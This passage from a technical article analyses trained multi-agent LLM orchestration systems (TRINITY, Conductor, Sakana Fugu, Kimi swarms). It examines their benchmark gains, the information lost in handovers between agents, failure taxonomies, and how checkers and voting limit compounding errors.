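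One round of evolution takes 512 runs of the team. Evolution reached 61.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 25 percent, because each run returns only "right" or "wrong" and each trainable number has a tiny effect on the outcome. Xu and colleagues also trained the planner to imitate the best choice of model for each question, which reached 59 percent. Extending imitation to five turns, with roles, would have required about 87 billion model calls just to find the best choices.

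The pool was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four smaller open models, counting two modes of Qwen3-32B separately. None of them was a domain specialist. Xu and colleagues also ran versions that still chose roles but sent every turn to the same model. Besides LiveCodeBench, they used MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and RLPR (general reasoning).

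| Version | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 61.5% | 88.0% | 91.6% | 40.7% | 70.4% |
| All models, no roles | 58.3% | 82.0% | 91.6% | 36.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 only | 59.5% | 75.7% | 90.7% | 37.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 46.5% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 43.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 39.1% | 82.3% | 88.2% | 34.9% | 61.1% |

The full team beats the GPT-5 version by 4.5 points on average, mostly because of MATH500. On RLPR, Gemini alone does better than the team. Sending each benchmark to its best single-worker version would give an average of 69.1 percent, 1.4 points below the team. The planner could have learned to do something similar, because a simple classifier could identify perfectly which of the four benchmarks a question came from using the planner's hidden states.

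These tests limited every answer to 4,096 tokens, with minimal reasoning. This exaggerates the differences between the models compared with normal use, where GPT-5 scores about 99 percent on MATH500. Xu and colleagues also tested recent LiveCodeBench problems without the limit. The team of models scored 86.2 percent, and GPT-5 alone scored 83.8. When limited to two turns, the team scored only 82.3 percent, so it needed more turns to overtake GPT-5. On these problems, the trained planner used only the three large commercial models and none of the open ones.

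TRINITY also had the highest average on four benchmarks it had not trained on, but by small margins. Its lead on AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, was 3.3 points, or one question.

### Conductor, a planner that writes the plan

A TRINITY planner can't tell a worker what to do. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained one that can. Their planner has 7 billion parameters and writes a complete plan of up to five steps as three lists:

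```
models   = [2, 0]
subtasks = ["Develop an efficient algorithm ...",
            "Implement the algorithm in Python ..."]
access   = [[], ["all"]]
```

In this example, adapted from a programming problem, model 2 designs the algorithm and model 0 writes the program. The third list sets which earlier results each worker receives, in this case none for model 2 and all for model 0. The planner can therefore get independent answers from two workers and have a third compare them.

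Nielsen and colleagues trained their planner with the same group-relative method as ToolOrchestra, using only 960 problems and 200 updates. A plan earned 0 if software could not read its lists, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. Early in training, the planner wrote reasonable subtasks but rarely asked a worker to check the answer. Later, it more often assigned one worker to plan, another to solve, and another to verify or improve the answer.

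With the same pool of workers as TRINITY but no tight limit on reasoning, the Conductor averaged 77.3 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5. It scored 87.5 percent on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), where the best worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 84.8. On LiveCodeBench it led GPT-5 by only 1 point. The comparison is demanding because Nielsen and colleagues used the highest score they could find for each worker, including scores from public leaderboards. They also let each worker revise its own answer up to five times under controlled conditions, and the Conductor still did better.

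In further training, Nielsen and colleagues gave the planner a random subset of the workers for each question, so that it learned to work with whichever models a user has. They also let it choose itself as a worker. When it does, it reads its first plan and the result, and either returns the answer or writes a new plan.

### Fugu, the commercial version

Sakana turned both methods into a product called Fugu. The announcement of the April 2026 beta version, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, includes results on three benchmarks:

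| Benchmark | Best single model | Fugu Mini | Fugu Ultra | Ultra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.4% (Gemini 3.1) | 92.4% | 95.1% | 0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.4% (Opus 4.6) | 90.4% | 93.2% | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53.4% (Opus 4.6) | 51.3% | 54.2% | 0.8 |

Fugu Ultra led its best member by less than a point on each benchmark, and Fugu Mini trailed the best member on all three. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a lead of 0.7 points is one or two questions. For Opus on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Sakana used Anthropic's score, which comes from a different harness, because Sakana's own runs of the model often timed out.

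Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), published in June, describes the released versions. The faster one, called simply Fugu, is a router based on TRINITY without the roles. To train it, Sakana ran every worker several times on each question and turned the average scores into target probabilities:

- p(j) = exp(r(j)/τ) / Σ exp(r(k)/τ)

Here r(j) is worker j's average score, τ controls how strongly the router favors the best worker, and the sum runs over all workers. If τ is 0.1 and two workers solve a question 90 and 60 percent of the time, the targets are 95 and 5 percent. If they solve it 90 and 85 percent of the time, the targets are 62 and 38 percent, so the router isn't trained to treat a near-tie as a clear win. Sakana then used an evolutionary algorithm to improve the router on long coding tasks, where it chooses a worker at every step.

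The stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, is a larger Conductor that writes plans of up to five steps. Its workers include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each worker can use tools.

| Benchmark | Best worker alone | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Ultra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 (Opus) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 4.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 78.2 (GPT) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 3.9 |
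| LiveCodeBench | 88.5 (Gemini) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 88.4 (GPT) | 87.8 | 90.8 | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 (Opus) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 84.2 (Opus) | 85.1 | 86.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3 (Gemini) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 1.2 |
| SciCode | 58.9 (Gemini) | 60.1 | 58.7 | −0.2 |
| τ³ Banking | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) | 21.7 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 74.3 (GPT) | 74.7 | 73.3 | −1.0 |
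| MRCRv2 | 94.8 (GPT) | 86.6 | 93.6 | −1.2 |

The largest leads are in coding. Fugu-Ultra has almost no lead on Humanity's Last Exam and none on tests of customer service or long documents.

Sakana AI ran the Fugu tests itself but took most of the comparison scores from elsewhere. *Sakana Fugu*, its launch statement of June 2026, attributes the comparison scores in its main chart to the companies that make the models. But according to the technical report's appendix, only some of the scores come from those companies. Others come from public leaderboards or the testing firms Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, and a few come from Sakana.

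This matters most for LiveCodeBench, where Fugu-Ultra has its largest lead. It scored 93.2 percent in both April and June, but its lead over the best worker grew from 0.8 to 4.7 points because the comparison scores fell. Gemini 3.1 fell from 90.3 to 88.5, and the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored lower in June than their predecessors had in April. The two tables may use different questions. In June, Sakana also repaired the grading software, which had been rejecting some valid programs, but took the workers' scores from Vals AI. If Vals AI's grader had the same fault, part of the lead came from the repair. Sakana also updated the software for SciCode and took the workers' scores from Artificial Analysis.

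Sakana's other experiments gave all the systems the same setup. In one, agents spent about 14 hours improving a small language model's training program, and each system had three runs. Fugu-Ultra's average error was 0.9774, and the best single model's was 0.9781. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same system. In a second test, the systems had to write a program to find the reading order of scattered characters in classical Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model scored 0.642. This lead is much larger, but the test had only 25 pages, and Sakana made it for this experiment.

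### A swarm of copies

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model (January 2026) to direct an "agent swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents. The sub-agents are copies of the same general model, so the planner doesn't choose among specialists. It only decides how to split the work and what to run in parallel. Moonshot trained the planner while keeping the sub-agents' weights fixed. Early in training, it also rewarded the planner for starting sub-agents, because a planner otherwise tends to do everything in sequence. Moonshot claims that the swarm finishes some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This approach is an alternative to directing domain experts, and it shows that developers can train a planner to delegate without them.

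### Specialists, repeated attempts or good choices

A trained team could beat its members because the planner sends each task to the model best at that kind of task, because the workers get more attempts and checks, or because domain specialists know things the generalists don't. Comparing each team with the single model that has the best average, and with the best model for each benchmark, helps to separate these explanations. The leads below are calculated from the published scores.

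| Planner | Best single model | Lead over that model (points) | Lead over the best model for each benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | GPT-5 with tools | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TRINITY | GPT-5 with the same roles | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Conductor | GPT-5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Fugu | GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Fugu-Ultra | GPT-5.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

TRINITY and Fugu-Ultra lose more than half of their lead when the user can choose a different model for each benchmark. A user could get that part of the gain just by knowing, for example, that Opus is good at software engineering. The ToolOrchestra figure falls from 2.3 to 0.1 points with OpenAI's own score for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the teams, because it picks the best model for each benchmark after the results are known.

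Choosing the wrong model can greatly lower a planner's score. Fugu scored 59.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, close to GPT-5.5's 58.6, but might have scored about 69 by sending every task to Opus. Differences in harness could explain some of this roughly 10-point gap.

Repeated attempts probably account for part of what remains. TRINITY's score without the token limit rose from 82.3 to 86.3 percent as the maximum number of turns increased from two to six. In one of Fugu-Ultra's plans, Gemini and GPT-5.5 independently answered a question about a computer game, and a second copy of Gemini combined their answers. Both first answers were partly wrong, in different places, but the combined answer was right. A single model could also answer twice and compare the results, though two copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake.

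The best evidence that more attempts are not the whole explanation comes from the single-worker versions of TRINITY, which had the same roles and maximum number of turns as the full team. The team's remaining lead of 1.4 points must come from mixing models within a benchmark, or from chance. In one of Sakana AI's examples of how mixing can help, GPT-5.5 built a software server and ran a check that appeared to confirm it was working. Opus then found that the check had reached an old server that was still running, and GPT-5.5 fixed the problem. The examples are persuasive illustrations of how the models complement each other, but Sakana selected them, and they don't show how often a second model makes things worse.

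Domain specialists account for little or none of the gain. The workers that Sakana names are all generalists, and its "specialist" is often a role assigned to one of them. In a code-breaking task, for example, Fugu-Ultra prompted GPT-5.5 to act as a mathematics specialist. A planner can use the differences between these generalists, but those differences arose as companies trained models for every kind of work. Only ToolOrchestra included models trained for a single domain, and its planner learned to almost never use them.

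None of these studies ran the same planner with and without its domain specialists. A fair test would use tasks on which a specialist has a clear advantage, as the chemistry model ether0 does in designing molecules. It would also need a third version in which the planner could use the specialist's share of the budget for extra calls to a generalist.

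## What is lost when agents pass work to each other

Even when a planner such as the Conductor lets a worker read every earlier result, the worker gets only the other workers' answers. It does not see the searches they ran, the options they rejected or the conversation in which the user explained what the job was for.

Suppose a company asks a planner to renew a software contract for less than $50,000, and adds that the legal department must approve any term longer than a year. After reading the old contract and comparing offers, the planner tells a worker to get the best price it can under $50,000. The worker finds a good discount on a three-year term and accepts it without legal approval. The worker followed its instructions, but the planner had left the approval rule out of them.

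### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what a message can carry. The mutual information of two quantities, written I(Y; X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, usually in bits. Let Y be the right answer to a task, X the full context the sender has, and M the message the sender writes from it. If the receiver computes its answer from M alone, then:

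- I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

An agent's message can't contain more information about the right answer than the context it came from. Rewording or discussing the message afterwards can't restore what it left out.

For example, suppose a factory's records show which of eight suppliers sent a faulty part, and all eight were equally likely beforehand. The records carry three bits of information about the answer, because three yes-or-no questions can single out one of eight. A summary that only narrows the answer to the four suppliers in Asia carries one bit, and someone who has only that summary will name the right supplier one time in four.

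Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to agents in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. An agent that has X can write the message M itself and then do whatever the receiver would have done with it, so the best possible use of X is at least as accurate as the best possible use of M. They conclude that, with equal amounts of reasoning, a single agent that uses its context perfectly can't do worse than a team whose members see only messages.

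They also looked for correct answers that a team found but dropped before its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a generalist, answered 1,175 questions that each required four linked facts, once alone and once as a team of a planner, a chain of workers and a final combiner. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and in 23 of these the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The team alone was right on 72 questions, 9 of which the single agent missed by dropping the correct answer. The single agent therefore led by 52 questions, and dropped answers account for 14 of that lead. In most of the other cases the team never reached the correct answer, often because it had drifted from the question.

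### What the inequality does not prove

Real models do not use their context perfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by giving the single agent a degraded version of the context, X′. The inequality still guarantees that X holds at least as much information as M, but X′ may hold less, so a good short message may be more useful than a long context that the model reads badly.

They tested this with Qwen3-30B, another generalist, by corrupting the context. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better than the team, but at 70 percent the team did better. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead at every level. Irrelevant text is closer than random tokens to what fills a working agent's context window, so the experiment shows that a team can overtake a single agent, but not that this happens in ordinary long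 tasks.

The inequality also assumes that the receiver has only the message. A worker with a search tool can find facts that were never in X. *PACE* (2026) lists other cases where teams can avoid the limit, such as tasks that need separate contexts or tools running in parallel.

The argument has another gap when the receiver is a trained specialist. The proof relies on the holder of X being able to imitate whatever the receiver would do with M, but a generalist planner can't imitate a chemistry model that has knowledge the planner lacks. Sending that model a question loses some context but adds knowledge of chemistry, and the inequality doesn't establish which matters more. The inequality applies most directly to role agents built on the same model as the planner, because they add no knowledge of their own.

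### The Cognition and Anthropic dispute

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its co-founder Walden Yan argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that teams of agents working in parallel were too fragile for serious products.

Yan's example is a planner that splits the job of cloning the game Flappy Bird between two workers, one for the background and one for the bird. The first worker misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Copying the user's request to both workers only partly helps, because they still lack any earlier conversation with the user and the results of any tools the planner used before dividing the work. He therefore recommends sharing an agent's full trace, meaning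 everything it read and did.

Even with full traces, the bird and the background can end up in clashing visual styles, because workers running at the same time can't see each other's choices. As Yan puts it, "Actions carry implicit decisions", and those decisions may conflict. A better summary could have included the dropped approval rule, but no summary could have told the first worker about a style that the second had not chosen yet.

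Yan's default was a single agent working through the whole task in one continuous context. When the context grows too long, another model compresses the history into its key details, events and decisions. Cognition had fine-tuned a small model for this. Yan admits that the compression is hard to get right. It is also a kind of handover from an agent to its own later steps, so a single agent loses information too if the task is long enough.

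Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) appeared the next day and reported large gains. A lead agent plans the research, starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent on an internal evaluation. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

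Anthropic published the 90.2 percent gain without the underlying scores, and the team could use more tokens than the single agent. By Anthropic's figures, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. This ratio is rough because the averages cover different tasks, but it exceeds the 2.7 times at which the team in the earlier cost example broke even. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". All the agents were generalists, so the gain is evidence for parallel searching and not for domain expertise.

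Anthropic described handover failures much like Yan's. When the planner gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the planner give each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

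Both companies were also cautious about coding. Anthropic wrote that teams are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and that most coding offers less parallel work than research does. Yan approved of how Anthropic's Claude Code used sub-agents at the time, mostly to answer well-defined questions rather than to write code. Most of the dispute disappears when reading and writing are considered separately, because workers editing the same program can damage each other's work more easily than workers searching different websites.

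### What Cognition and Anthropic have done since

Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that Cognition was using teams of agents in its products. Yan still thought that having many agents write in parallel was impractical for most software. In the arrangements that worked, one agent made the changes while others gave advice or criticism.

In one of them, a second copy of Devin reviews the code the first has written. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58 percent of them severe. The review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which seems to contradict his earlier advice to share everything. He explains that the coding agent may have worked for hours and filled its context with old commands and abandoned ideas, while the reviewer sees only the changes and looks up what it needs. The coding agent then decides which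 criticisms to accept, because it knows more about what the user wants. Here a short message worked better in practice than a long context, though Yan gives no rate of false alarms and no comparison with a single agent that spends the same effort checking.

Cognition has also built a manager Devin that divides large jobs among child Devins. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and they wrote as if the children could see information that had never been sent to them. By default, children did not pass on findings that were important to the others. Yan attributes this to models rarely having been trained in settings where such messages mattered.

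According to Yan, Anthropic has used many agents to build a C compiler of about 100,000 lines and has begun testing a feature that lets its smaller models consult its larger ones. He points out that a compiler has a simple, checkable test of success, which most real software lacks. That may be why agents writing in parallel could build it, since the test exposes conflicts between two agents' work even if neither told the other what it had decided.

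### The 14 failure types of Cemri and colleagues

Company reports describe selected failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected failures systematically from seven frameworks that use teams of agents with assigned roles, including MetaGPT and Magentic-One. Experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and derived the failure categories from them.

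Three annotators then labeled 15 traces independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model applied the finished scheme to a set that now has more than 1,600 traces. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. The shares below are percentages of all the failures identified.

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
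| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
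| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ends too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

Only about 15 percent of these failures are plainly losses of information between agents: lost history, restarted conversations, unasked questions, withheld information and ignored input. An agent working alone can also repeat steps or act against its own reasoning. But the labels record symptoms, so a failure labeled as a worker disobeying a requirement may have happened because the planner never passed the requirement on. Without traces from single agents on the same tasks, we can't tell from the percentages how many failures came from using a team.

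Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, a team of agents with assigned roles, modeled on a software company. On 32 programming tasks, clearer role descriptions raised its success rate from 25 to 34.4 percent. Changing the workflow so that the team continued until its work passed a final review raised the rate to 40.6 percent. With that change, the team completed five more tasks than the original but still failed on 19.

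### Studies with newer models

The closest successor with current models is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that serve different people or companies. It covers more than 2,500 runs with generalists such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private documents and tools. Some agents had opposing interests, but the largest group of scenarios was cooperative legal work, in which a lead agent coordinated others that held the missing documents.

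The agents often failed to contact one another. The lead agent could look up the other agents in a directory, but whether it asked for a document depended mostly on whether it had been told in its instructions that another agent had the document. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted that agent.

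When delegating, planners also dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions in the instructions, such as price ceilings, limits on renewals and approval requirements, much as in the software contract example. Even when information did get through, an agent could record it wrongly. One agent named the right computer in its prose but entered the wrong one in the official record. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation.

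These results show that stronger models have not eliminated handover failures. We can't tell from them whether the failures have become rarer, because the tasks differ from those of Cemri and colleagues, and coordination is harder when information is divided among the agents.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the older labels to newer models. Incorrect checking appeared in 66 percent of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash but in 14 percent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 percent for Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures depend on who applies the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges may disagree about the specific cause of a failure even with the same evidence and definitions.

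### Remedies and their costs

Shared files are the simplest way to avoid retelling results. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares divided work to a game of telephone. Anthropic makes the same comparison, and its remedy is for workers to save reports or code to files and send the planner only a reference, so later agents can open the original.

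Sharing full traces gives agents more to read. Suppose five workers each produce a 20,000-token trace. If each reads the other four in full, the team reads 400,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if they read 500-token summaries instead. Full traces also fill the context windows that the team was supposed to keep clear. A sensible compromise is to send the summary with a link to the trace, but then the receiving worker has to recognize when the summary is not enough.

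A fixed message format can protect known requirements. If every instruction has fields for the budget and required approvals, software can copy them unchanged from one agent to the next, so no model paraphrases them. This would have preserved the legal department's rule in the contract example. A format works less well for unexpected information, because its designer has to know in advance what will matter. In the battery example, the format might not have had a field for the remark that a lower concentration might avoid the patent.

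Letting only one agent write prevents conflicting edits but limits the speedup. If writing takes 60 percent of the time, the team can be at most about 1.7 times as fast, even if helpers do everything else instantly.

Workers that can ask questions can recover facts the planner left out, but only if they know something is missing, and each exchange takes time. In some of Shekkizhar and colleagues' growing teams, agents kept asking one another for information and never submitted an answer. Conversation can also spread mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. Recording each agent's answer before the discussion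 would at least preserve the evidence of disagreement.

A more experimental remedy is for agents to pass internal representations instead of text. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. One copy of a model can pass these to another, so the second copy doesn't have to read the text itself. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the keys and values take up about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 10,000-token context requires about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with perhaps 40 kilobytes as text. People can't read such messages, which makes errors harder to trace. Different models also store different numbers, so they need a trained translator between them. If each pair of models needed a separate translator for each direction, 100 specialists would need 9,900 translators. This method therefore suits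 copies of one model much better than a collection of experts from different developers.

### When the workers are true specialists

Cognition's experience offers some evidence about specialists. In 2024, many coding products had a large model describe a change in words and a small specialist model rewrite the file. Yan recalls that the small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, generalist models had improved enough that a single model more often decided on the change and made it.

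Cognition also had trouble with the opposite arrangement, in which its fast coding model, SWE-1.5, consulted the stronger generalist Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-1.5 was poor at recognizing when it needed help and choosing what to ask. Cognition got better results by sending the larger model the full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?", but Yan writes that SWE-1.5 was still not good enough for the arrangement to work well. When Cognition paired frontier models from the Claude and GPT families, it saw real gains on the hardest problems. SWE-1.5 was smaller and more specialized than those models, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the trouble.

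Some losses should grow with specialization. Role agents built on one model share a vocabulary and many tendencies, so they will often interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way, while separately trained experts may not. "Significant" has a technical meaning in a statistical report and a different one in a contract, and a planner that passes the word from one expert to another may miss the change. Specialists may also be worse at following an output format, as some medical models are. The hardest loss to prevent is probably that of a finding that seems minor in the specialist's field but matters in another, because nothing prompts the specialist to report it or the planner to request it.

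Other losses have little to do with how the workers were trained. A planner can lose an approval rule whether it is instructing a chemistry model or a copy of itself, and shared files help in both cases. Nobody appears to have measured how handover losses change when the same team uses trained specialists instead of role agents. The failure rates of role agents probably understate how often specialists would miscommunicate, though they don't imply that specialists would have less domain knowledge.

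## How errors build up across many steps and how checking limits them

A worker can get its part of the task wrong even when no important information is lost in the handovers. Suppose the battery maker's decision depends on six questions: how well the additive works at 3 percent, how well it works at 1.5 percent, which concentrations the patent covers, whether the patent is valid, what a license would cost, and how many sales a shorter battery life would lose. Even if each worker is right 95 percent of the time, a mistake on any question could lead to the wrong recommendation.

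### When every part must be right

The chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances. If each of n parts is right with probability p, then:

- chance that the whole is right = p^n

For six parts at 95 percent, this is 0.95^6, or 73.5 percent. A checker that catches and repairs 80 percent of errors cuts the error rate of each part from 5 to 1 percent, which raises the chance for the whole to 94.1 percent. A checker with the same blind spots as the workers might catch only 30 percent of errors, which gives 80.8 percent. The differences grow with the number of parts:

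| Checker | Each part right | 6 parts | 20 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 73.5% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 96.5% | 80.8% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 99% | 94.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |

The same formula applies when a single agent works through all six parts. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) applies it to sales-tax cases with five required subtasks, where the exponent is five however many workers share them. A team adds handovers, which can also fail. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) counts misunderstandings between agents in 53.3 percent of the 1,642 role-agent runs that Cemri and colleagues collected. If each of the six parts needed a handover that worked 98 percent of the time, the unchecked team's success rate would fall from 73.5 to 65.1 percent.

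### Independence, repair and false alarms

These figures assume that errors are independent, that the checker repairs every error it catches, and that it never rejects a correct answer.

In practice, errors often occur together. If the planner misunderstands which battery the company plans to sell, all six parts may be wrong. In the extreme case where the parts always succeed or fail together, the whole is right 95 percent of the time, so p^n is too low an estimate. But a checker that works from the same misunderstanding will miss all six errors.

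Repairs can also fail. If only half of them succeed, the checker that catches 80 percent of errors gives a success rate of 83.3 percent for the whole task instead of 94.1 percent. A common alternative is to have the worker try again until the checker accepts an answer. The accuracy of the result then equals the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, out of 100 first attempts the checker accepts 95 right answers and 1 wrong one, so its precision is 95/96, or 99 percent, almost as good as perfect repair. This works only if each retry is independent of the earlier ones. A worker that lacks information about a court ruling will keep giving the wrong answer until the checker misses the error.

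When most answers are already right, a checker's false alarms can do more harm than the errors it misses. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, compared the verdicts of model judges with those of human experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 42 of 45 wrong answers but rejected 7 of 55 right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging its own answers, caught 20 of 28 wrong ones and rejected 2 of 72 right ones. Suppose a team's task has six parts, each right 95 percent of the time before checking, and half of all false alarms lead a worker to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The whole task would then be right 67.3 percent of the time with Claude's rates, which is worse than with no checker, and 84.6 percent of the time with Gemini's.

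### The failure bound and the central checker

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit on how often an unchecked team fails. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each of n workers errs with probability 1 − p, then:

- team's failure rate ≤ n × (1 − p)

The team's failure rate is at most n times one agent's failure rate on a single part. For the battery team this limit is 30 percent, and the exact figure is 26.5 percent if errors are independent. An agent doing all six parts alone would have the same limit, so the bound is not evidence that teams fail more often than single agents on the same task.

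If a central checker catches a share d of the errors, Banu's limit falls to n × (1 − p) × (1 − d), which is 6 percent for the battery team if d is 80 percent. A planner is well placed to do this checking because it sees all the results and the original task. It could notice that the chemist assumed 3 percent and the lawyer 1.5, a mismatch neither worker could see alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured less error amplification in centralized teams and attributes this to such cross-checking.

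Banu's formula leaves out mistakes made by the planner, which checks every result. If the planner spoils 5 percent of final answers, the team's success rate falls from 94.1 to 89.4 percent. If it spoils 22 percent, checking no longer improves the success rate. The planner's blind spots also affect every part of the task, not just the parts done by one worker.

Adding layers of supervisors does not remove this weakness, since a supervisor at the top must still combine the results, and the added layers can lose information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question. By its formulas, if each worker is wrong 20 percent of the time, a supervisor who sees all nine votes is wrong 2.0 percent of the time. If three middle supervisors each pass up only the majority verdict of three workers, the error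 rate rises to 3.0 percent. If they pass up the vote counts instead, it returns to 2.0 percent.

### Voting and the million-step task

Voting replaces the checker with repeated attempts. Suppose three workers answer the same question independently, each right 95 percent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.95^3 = 85.7 percent) or exactly two are (3 × 0.95^2 × 0.05 = 13.5 percent), which totals 99.3 percent. If workers vote on each of six parts, the whole is right 95.7 percent of the time. This is slightly better than using the checker that catches 80 percent of errors, but it takes three times as many worker calls. Voting lowers accuracy if workers tend to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question that each worker gets right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35 percent of the time.

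*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this method much further. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution on their own had failed beyond five or six disks.

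MAKER gave each move to a separate call of the same small generalist, GPT-4.1 mini:

1. The prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model wrote the next move and the position that would result.
3. Software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format.
4. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
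5. The winning position went into the prompt for the next move.

If a right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins with this probability, where k is the required lead:

- 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each answer has a 95 percent chance of being right and voting stops once one answer leads by three, the winning answer is right 99.985 percent of the time, and reaching a decision takes about 3.3 answers on average. Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in a thousand for short answers. At that rate, accepting the first answer every time would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million-move puzzle. Requiring a lead of two would complete the puzzle about 35 percent of the time, and a lead of three 99.9 percent of the time. The method scales well because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

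Discarding suspicious answers helped because some errors were not random. When an answer ran past about 700 tokens, the model's reasoning had often become confused, and accuracy dropped to around 90 percent. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

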